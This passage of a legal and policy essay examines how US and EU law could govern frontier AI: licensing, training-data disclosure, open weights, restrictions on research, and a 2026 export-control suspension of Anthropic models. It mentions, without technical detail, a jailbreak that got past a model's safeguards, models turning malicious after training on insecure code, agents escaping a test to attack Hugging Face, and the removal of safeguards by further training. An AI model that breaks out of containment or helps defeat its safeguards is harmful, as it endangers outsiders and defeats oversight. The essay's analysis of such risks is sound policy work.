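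Mark and Scher compare the weapons test with the restrictions on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They see the test as an attempt to prevent dangerous conduct and DeepSeek's restrictions as censorship. But they concede that training can have side effects. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. A company that retrained its model to pass a safety test could similarly change what the model said about politics without meaning to.

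*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) has been cited to show that courts may accept a restriction before any harm occurs. The Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to organisations the government had listed as terrorist, and did not require proof that those organisations were planning an attack on the United States. The case helps regulators, but the group wanted to work directly with known organisations, whereas a developer who publishes a model addresses everyone, including medical researchers.

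### An approval scheme that could survive

Suppose Congress passed a statute that named a few dangers, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. Each developer of a very capable model would have to give an agency access to it for 30 days. The developer could release the model on day 31 unless the agency filed its test results with a court. The court would then have another 30 days to decide whether to block the release, and could hear dangerous details in private.

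This scheme would come close to meeting *Freedman*'s requirements, but it's weaker than the regime that Mark and Scher describe elsewhere in their paper, in which a developer has to demonstrate that its model is safe. Governments approve medicines this way, so an unproven drug stays off the market. Under *Freedman*, the cinema may show the film if the censor cannot prove his case. If tests could not rule out that a model would help novices make a weapon, which is the kind of case that worries officials most, an agency would block the model under the medicines rule but would have to allow it under *Freedman*.

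A legislature could divide the burden of proof between the company and the government. The company would have to run specified tests and hand over the results, and officials could refuse any application that left them out. The government would then have to prove that the model was dangerous. This seems fair, because the company can produce the evidence most easily, and officials who want to forbid something should be able to say what is wrong with it. The rule would still let through some models whose dangers the tests had missed.

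### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped the release of a frontier model without any such statute. Anthropic had just launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees and that the company had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

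The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). He said it could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models could find them.

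Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The order was an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies that export chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

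The rule fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as receiving an export. Under the regulations, a company also exports technology when it "releases" it to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code.

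The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough. The regulations do not count giving a foreigner object code inside the country as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible for weights and perhaps for some dangerous outputs, but not clearly for all use of a model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because its members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

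The department soon began to relax the order. Tech Policy Press reports that the department first exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of organisations and their foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that users began to regain access on 1 July, and that neither side described any technical change. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

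For 18 days, the United States had something close to a licence requirement for one company's models, with almost none of the safeguards in *Freedman*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The department had published no standard for models to meet and, as far as is known, set itself no deadline. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

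The jailbreak may have been dangerous, but outsiders had no good way to find out, and they had some reason to suspect favouritism. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly did not plan to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the Defense Secretary, who had already fallen out with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government is going to license models at all.

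### Facts a company must publish

A disclosure rule does not stop anyone from releasing a model, but it raises a separate First Amendment problem because the government has limited power to compel speech. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether it contains personal or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected it. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law. It objected to the compelled speech and to the loss of trade secrets, which it considers property under the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

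On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech because it gave customers information for choosing between products. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a developer had used medical data. He found nothing in the statute to support xAI's claim that California was trying to influence Grok's opinions.

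Bernal then applied the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), under which a rule must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He could have chosen a more lenient test for plain factual statements, but he noted that the Supreme Court had mostly used it for misleading advertisements. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it probably would. The evidence might still show that such general summaries do not help consumers much.

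xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's description of the summaries as "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports transparency laws because they help people decide as consumers and as citizens. The argument about citizens gives a better account of why training data matters, but it could hurt California in court, since judges protect political speech more strongly than commercial speech.

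While the appeal was pending, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* reports that on 9 November 2026 the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court blocked two other requirements, one to report the emissions of independent suppliers and customers and one to report climate-related risks. It thought both requirements went beyond commercial speech, so California had to meet the strictest test and had probably failed it.

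Nine days later, a Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The panel had still not ruled in early December.

The climate ruling supports AB 2013, because what data a developer trains on is a fact about its own business. The ruling gives less support to SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A developer could compare this requirement to the climate-risk reports that the court blocked. California could answer that SB 53 concerns the company's own product and safety procedures. A confidential incident report is easier to defend than either of these public disclosures, because the company tells an official what happened and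 does not have to address the public.

### A product on the European market

A court in the European Union could judge a rule about model weights without first deciding whether weights are speech. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a product that a provider places on the market. A provider whose model passes the Act's compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can later order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, much as California's AB 2013 requires.

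A company that objected would probably rely on the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises. Judges would then test whether the rule was proportionate, asking whether it helped to achieve a legitimate aim, whether a milder rule would work as well, and whether the burden was excessive compared with the benefit. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for copyright infringement, permanently and at its own expense. In 2013 it upheld a rule that let broadcasters show short extracts of events to which a rival had exclusive rights, while paying the rival no more than the cost of providing access.

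An approval requirement for every AI model would probably fail this test, because officials could protect the public just as well by examining only the most capable ones. A requirement limited to models that had shown a serious ability to help with weapons would be more likely to pass if the Commission could show that an order issued after release would come too late.

Europeans have a right to free expression too, but it does not rule out licensing in the same way. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasting, television and cinema companies. The European Court of Human Rights permits prior restraints, though it examines them with particular care.

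The European method has the advantage that the state must justify a heavy burden more fully than a light one, however judges classify what it regulates. It also gives a legislature more room for error, since European judges often defer to lawmakers on complicated technical questions. This deference is reasonable when officials test whether a model helps people make weapons, but it would be dangerous if they began to treat a chatbot's opinions about the government as a product defect.

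### Weights that nobody can recall

The best argument for controlling a model before release is that release may be irreversible, which applies mainly to developers who publish their weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours. It can also add safeguards and close a criminal's account. None of this works once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, and Mark and Scher warn that users can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

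Suppose a dangerous model does the same expected damage each month until somebody withdraws it or defences catch up. If the developer hosts the model and officials take a month to discover the danger, the public is exposed for that month. If the developer has published the weights and defences take three years to catch up, the public is exposed for 36 months. Officials who would accept a 3.6% chance that a hosted model was dangerous should therefore accept only a 0.1% chance for a published one.

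But officials should count only the damage that their refusal would prevent. If a foreign company has already published an equally capable model, a criminal can use that one, and blocking the domestic model mainly deprives honest users of it. NDTV Profit reports a similar complaint from critics of the Fable 5 suspension, who said it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. The argument against blocking is weaker if the domestic model is clearly better at the dangerous task.

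Publishing weights also has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully provide. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine it without the developer's permission. The EU's AI Act recognises some of these benefits by exempting open-source models from certain documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

The First Amendment objection is also at its strongest here. A researcher who posts weights for anyone to study is doing something much closer to what Bernstein did than a company that sells access to a hosted model as a service. A newspaper article can't be taken back once people have read it, even if a court later finds it unlawful, yet American judges rarely allow the government to stop one in advance. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for control only if there is also good evidence of serious danger.

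On balance, it strengthens the case for testing the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights, but not for a general ban on open models. The tests should include versions with the safeguards removed, because criminals will remove them too. A developer could also host a model for a few months before publishing the weights, so that misuse comes to light while the company can still respond. Officials who want to forbid publication altogether should have to show that the model gives substantial help with a serious crime and that criminals could not get similar help from a model already in circulation.

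## May a state restrict AI research and its publication?

A ban on publishing a model's weights achieves little if anyone may publish the method for training an equally capable model. Some people who fear advanced AI therefore want states to control research as well. But a state can restrict research by refusing a grant or by jailing a lecturer, and an argument that justifies the first may not justify the second.

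### Money, experiments and ideas

Suppose a university team finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute. The government could respond in several ways.

A government could refuse to fund further AI research. Researchers may look for another sponsor, and nobody has a right to a research grant, so the government needs only a sensible reason to spend the money elsewhere. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld funds from experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but it did not ban the experiments. However, a government may not use its money to control everything a recipient says. In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled that American charities did not have to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS abroad.

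The government could also forbid a dangerous experiment, such as giving agents trained by the new method free access to the internet. Laws against testing drugs on people without their consent similarly restrict doctors. The team could still discuss the method, publish it and test it more safely. Officials would have to show that the experiment endangered somebody, as they would for any other risky activity.

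A government can restrict ideas themselves, as well as research funding and experiments. It could make the team hold back its paper for 90 days while other companies prepared defences. It could classify the result, so that only people with official permission could read it. Or it could forbid anyone to look for more efficient training methods.

Restrictions on ideas need a stronger justification because a paper harms nobody until a reader acts on it. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Most papers on training methods are more like the newspaper article. Longer and broader restrictions also need a stronger justification. A delay keeps a paper from readers for a few months. Classification can last for decades, and outsiders cannot judge whether it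 was necessary because they cannot read the classified work. A ban on a line of inquiry also prevents discoveries, including some that might have made AI safer.

### Why research should be free

Citizens need independent evidence about AI to decide how their government should regulate and use it. If officials could classify any finding about what models can do, they could hide the failures of models their own departments had bought. Christiano's argument for an equal say would be a poor defence of this power, since voters cannot judge a policy when the government controls all the evidence about it.

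Researchers also find mistakes by reading and repeating one another's work. In AI, the same discovery often makes models both safer and more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research and also helped turn language models into popular products. A ban on improving capabilities might have stopped this work, though an exemption for safety research might have allowed it.

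Officials have a poor record of predicting which research will matter. From 1948 the Soviet government suppressed modern genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories, which set back Soviet biology for a generation. American officials classed encryption as a weapon until 1996, and online banking now depends on it. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation. An official looking for dangerous research that year could easily have missed it.

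Secrecy has sometimes worked, however. Mark and Scher describe how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, led scientists in withholding nuclear results before the United States entered the Second World War. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough. This is good evidence for withholding a particular result in an emergency, but weaker evidence for giving officials a general power over science, because physicists who understood the measurement made the decision themselves.

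### Freedom of research in American and European law

The US Constitution does not mention research. In 1967, in a case about professors who had refused to certify that they were not communists, the Supreme Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment". Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research at universities, and probably at companies too, though perhaps less strongly. This protection mainly covers publishing and teaching, and the Court has never recognised a general right to carry out experiments. An American government can therefore usually forbid an experiment for ordinary safety reasons, but would find it much harder to justify a ban on publishing the results.

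Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects academic freedom and scientific research itself, which "shall be free of constraint". In 2020 the Court of Justice relied partly on this article when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had pushed the Central European University to move to Vienna.

The EU and its member states can still limit the right by a law that is proportionate and respects the right's essence. A rule against connecting dangerous AI agents to the internet would probably meet these conditions, but a permanent ban on research into more efficient AI training would be much more doubtful. European governments have also delayed publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest, received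 the licence and published the paper.

### Secret from the moment of creation

American law treats nuclear weapons research very differently from other science. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category "restricted data", which covered information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Congress added weapon design to the category in 1954.

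Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books, and stays secret until officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The 1954 Act relaxed these rules by letting companies receive some of the data for civil nuclear power, and it directed officials to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" where security allowed.

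Mark and Scher think the Atomic Energy Act could be a model for classifying AI research, though Congress would have to pass a new law because no agency has the power to do this. The case for secrecy is in one way stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a person who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas a person who knows a better training method may need only computers that anyone can buy or rent. But the wide availability of computers also makes the method harder to keep secret, since many more people can discover it themselves. Under a born-secret rule for AI, a student who thought of a more efficient way to train models could commit a crime by telling her classmates.

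### The H-bomb article

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can stop a magazine from publishing a born secret. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, asked the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in science and no security clearance. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the government's permission and worked out how a hydrogen bomb is built. He thought citizens could not have informed opinions about nuclear weapons if only officials understood them.

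A professor who saw a draft sent it to the Department of Energy, which told the editors that the article contained restricted data. When they refused to withdraw it, the government went to court. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the United States District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records that on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade the magazine to communicate any restricted data in the article. He said he would have to think "long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

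The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The government relied on several cabinet secretaries and on Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate. In 1950 *Scientific American* had burned 3,000 copies of an issue at the government's request because it contained an article by Bethe. Morland and his editors could not attend the secret hearing because they had refused security clearances that would have bound them to silence. Their lawyers attended but could not tell them what was said.

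Later in March, Warren extended the ban until a full trial. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", whereas a mistaken ruling for the government would take away some freedom of the press. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) that he feared the case might set "a dangerous precedent".

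The secret did not last. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the ban in place. Government scientists complained that the lawsuit itself had confirmed that Morland's design was roughly correct. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator describing what he had worked out and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government then abandoned its case as pointless, and on 1 October the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in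 November.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for judges in classification cases. The opinion does not bind other courts, as Mark and Scher point out, and no higher court decided whether Warren was right. The ban delayed publication by about eight months, but by the end even the government thought it no longer served a purpose.

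### Could an AI paper meet the test?

Warren had to apply the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in the Pentagon Papers case, which let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. He would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The classic example of information that a government may suppress is the sailing date of a troopship in wartime, because an enemy who learns it can sink the ship.

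Mark and Scher call this kind of ban a "classic" prior restraint, as opposed to a licensing scheme with deadlines and access to a court. They conclude that a ban on publishing AI research could meet the test only with hard evidence of the danger. They note that the government could point to the known power of the hydrogen bomb, but nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They wrote in September 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack does not weaken their conclusion much, because the damage came from running the agents, not from publishing a paper.

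Most AI papers would fail Stewart's test even if their subject was dangerous. For a paper on a more efficient training method to lead to harm, a reader would have to make the method work, obtain the chips, train a model that turned out to be dangerous, and then misuse it or lose control of it. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of happening, harm would follow one time in 16. That risk may be alarming, but it does not mean harm would "surely" follow, as the test requires. The harm would not be immediate either, since the training alone could take months.

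A few publications could come closer. Suppose tests had shown that a model with published weights would, without its safeguards, substantially help someone make a pandemic virus. A paper with working instructions for removing those safeguards might let a criminal start work on the virus the same day. A judge could reasonably delay publication while officials tried to restrict the materials the criminal would need.

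Warren's reasoning would permit much more restriction. The government had told him only that the article would substantially increase the risk of more countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner. If courts accept an increased risk as "immediate" harm whenever the possible disaster is big enough, officials could suppress almost any important AI result by describing a terrible enough future. Stewart's stricter version is therefore safer. A lawsuit would also reveal to rivals which result the government considered important, as it did in Morland's case.

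### A draft treaty that restricts research

The most detailed proposal for restricting AI research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

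Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce. This covers better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across many sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. An international body would class restricted work as either controlled or prohibited, and could change the definitions. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

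Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary because a limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention with the same effect would shorten that period to less than two and a half years.

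This argument is right that if a permanent limit on compute were the only way to prevent extinction, states would have to slow research as well. The conclusion depends on that premise, though, and Scher and colleagues rest much of their case on experts' guesses that the chance of extinction is about 10%. Such guesses may justify a great deal of testing and preparation, but they seem too uncertain to justify punishing someone for teaching a class.

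The ban would also be hard to apply where the treaty most needed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they also worry that a small group might find an entirely different way to build AI that runs on ordinary computers, and concede that this group would be much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance with research restrictions, but leaves open which research should be restricted. Researchers would need to know this before a state could fairly punish them for breaking the rules.

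Scientists have accepted narrower limits. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The guidelines restricted laboratory work but not publication. AI researchers could make a similar agreement about experiments with agents that copy themselves or break into other people's computers.

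### When the experiment can act

A paper about an AI training method is speech, but a training run may involve a model that writes programs, uses the internet and affects people who never agreed to take part. The difference is like that between a biologist's paper and a virus in her laboratory, which can infect people. A company does not gain a right to endanger others by calling a training run research.

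The EU's AI Act mainly applies once a product goes on the market or into use. It exempts research, testing and development before then, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts models and systems developed and put into use solely for scientific research. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess risks that arise during development, but only if they place such models on the European market.

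These exemptions protect a doctoral student well, but OpenAI's agent tests in July 2026 would probably also have counted as laboratory testing until the agents got out. A better exemption would depend on whether an experiment could affect outsiders as well as whether the developer intended to sell the result.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to development too, including training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assesses severe risks from models the company has released and, in some cases, from models it uses internally that might evade oversight. With a safety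 case before training, the company would assess the risks while it could still change the experiment.

The case would have to focus mostly on the conditions of the run, since the finished model would not exist yet. The company could explain how it would protect the weights from theft, which tools the model would have, how the barrier around the model would work, who would watch it, and what would make them stop the run. Officials could check most of this without judging whether the scientific idea behind the run was good.

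Compute is a poor guide to how much a company should have to prove about a training run's safety. A very large run on text alone, without access to tools or outside networks, may endanger nobody while it is under way. A much smaller run that trains agents to break into software could harm strangers within hours if its containment failed. The state has good reason to demand a safety case for the smaller run, even though a rule limited to frontier training might miss it. For the larger run, the safety case should focus on the security of the weights and on what the company will do when it first connects the model to tools.

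Requiring a company to write a safety case and send it to a regulator is a form of disclosure. If the company also had to wait for the regulator to accept the case, the requirement would become approval before training. In that case, officials should have to name a specific weakness, such as an unmonitored internet connection, before they could delay training. Even this rule would favour companies like OpenAI, which can afford a large safety staff, over university teams. The state could reduce that advantage by publishing standard designs for sealed test environments and letting any team that used one begin without writing its own safety case.

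## Who within a state may make the rules?

Congress could require a company to produce a safety case before training agents to break into software. A federal agency might try to require one under an existing statute, the president might ask companies for one, and California's legislature might pass its own law. The company would do the same paperwork in all four cases. But constitutions divide power among public bodies, so a good rule can come from a body that lacks the authority to make it.

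### Old statutes and new models

American agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and most of the statutes they could apply to AI are much older than today's models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, protects consumers mainly through a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case in which officials had made herring boat owners pay for observers to monitor their catch, although the statute did not clearly allow this. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Congress may also still expressly leave a choice to an agency, such as how strict a safety standard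 should be.

The major questions doctrine limits agencies further. An agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act for a plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Congress had not clearly given the agency that power.

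Suppose the FTC declared it "unfair" to release an untested frontier model and required every developer to get its permission first. Under *Chevron*, it could have argued that the word was ambiguous and its reading reasonable. A judge would now interpret the word herself, and she would probably add that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to license a whole industry. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a developer that told customers it had tested a model when it had not, because that is ordinary deception. The Food and Drug Administration can assess AI software that reads X-rays, since Congress has long let it regulate medical devices. Old statutes can therefore support a good deal of regulation of how people use AI, but probably not a general licensing requirement for models.

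Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval scheme, and they warn that even an agency with a clear statute might be too slow. It normally has to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and then defend the final version in court. If this took two years and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would have fallen ninefold before the rule took effect.

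Christiano's argument from equal say supports leaving the largest decisions to Congress, because voters can remove their legislators but do not elect the FTC's commissioners. But Justice Elena Kagan argued in her *West Virginia* dissent that members of Congress often choose broad words deliberately, because they know they lack expertise and cannot foresee every problem. The doctrine also lets judges, who are neither elected nor expert, decide which questions are major. And if Congress is deadlocked, a serious danger may go unregulated.

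Congress could meet most of these concerns by naming the dangers itself and leaving the technical details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, takes roughly this approach. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), Congress would define catastrophic risk, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could also raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so Congress would probably have to pass another statute to cover a smaller model that proved dangerous.

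*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would also limit what the executive could do without Congress. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but no other official, "including the President", could restrict a model on that ground. The first suspension order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing and see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

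Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. But even under the bill, a judge could review a first order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary made it final. The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 18 days, so similar ones could begin and end before any court considered whether the evidence supported them. An official might also avoid the bill's procedure by giving a different reason for the restrictions, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

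### The White House Accord

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and the White House has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump, in an order of 2 June, asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the policy an important step and said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026).

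Officials then wrote a framework to carry out the order, but the public could not read it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published on 9 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged President Trump to release the framework and objected to "a confidential process" for giving the government early access.

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. No court can enforce the Accord, although the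 signatories said its measures might later become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains hardly any promises. A company that freely promised to admit an auditor would have a moral duty to do so, even on Simmons's strict theory of consent and even if no court would enforce it. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. In the security agreements its writer negotiated with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, a government lawyer would have struck out both words. The only thing the signatories say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the document more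 generously, as a commitment to work with an outside auditor, but notes that the Accord names neither a common auditor nor a testing method.

The Accord also does little about the race between companies. A developer that delays a release to run a safety test still cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same, and companies that did not sign have made no commitment. The Accord might gain some legal force indirectly, because the FTC could sue a company for deception if it told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had.

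Abiri sets out three conditions for perceived legitimacy: people recognise the rules as publicly authored, can follow the reasons for them, and have a real chance to contest decisions. These conditions are also a fair test of an arrangement that cannot rely on force.

The Accord does worst at letting people contest decisions. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, and neither rivals nor the public can challenge the committee's decisions. No legislature or agency wrote the rules after a public hearing. Voters can see who signed them, which they could not do with the confidential framework that followed the June order, but most of the signatories run the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

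The record on reasons is mixed. The Accord is one page long, so anyone can read it, but it does not settle how safe a model has to be. Abiri also advises governments to keep their vocabulary stable so that people can learn the rules. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed, and gave officials 60 days to propose a definition.

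People may accept the Accord anyway. Abiri cites research in which Chinese respondents viewed a policy more favorably, even online censorship, when it took a proper legal form, although fair treatment had a larger effect. A formal signing at the White House could similarly reassure people without making any model safer.

### When officials only ask

Governments often get what they want without issuing an order, as they did with OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without a dissenting vote. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

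Asking developers to act has some advantages over legislating. Officials can make a request in an afternoon, adapt it to one company's model and drop it when the danger passes. For example, a developer can usefully agree, without a statute, to wait a week while the government warns hospitals about a software flaw. The Utah letter was fairly ordinary politics, since the senators remained free to pass the bill.

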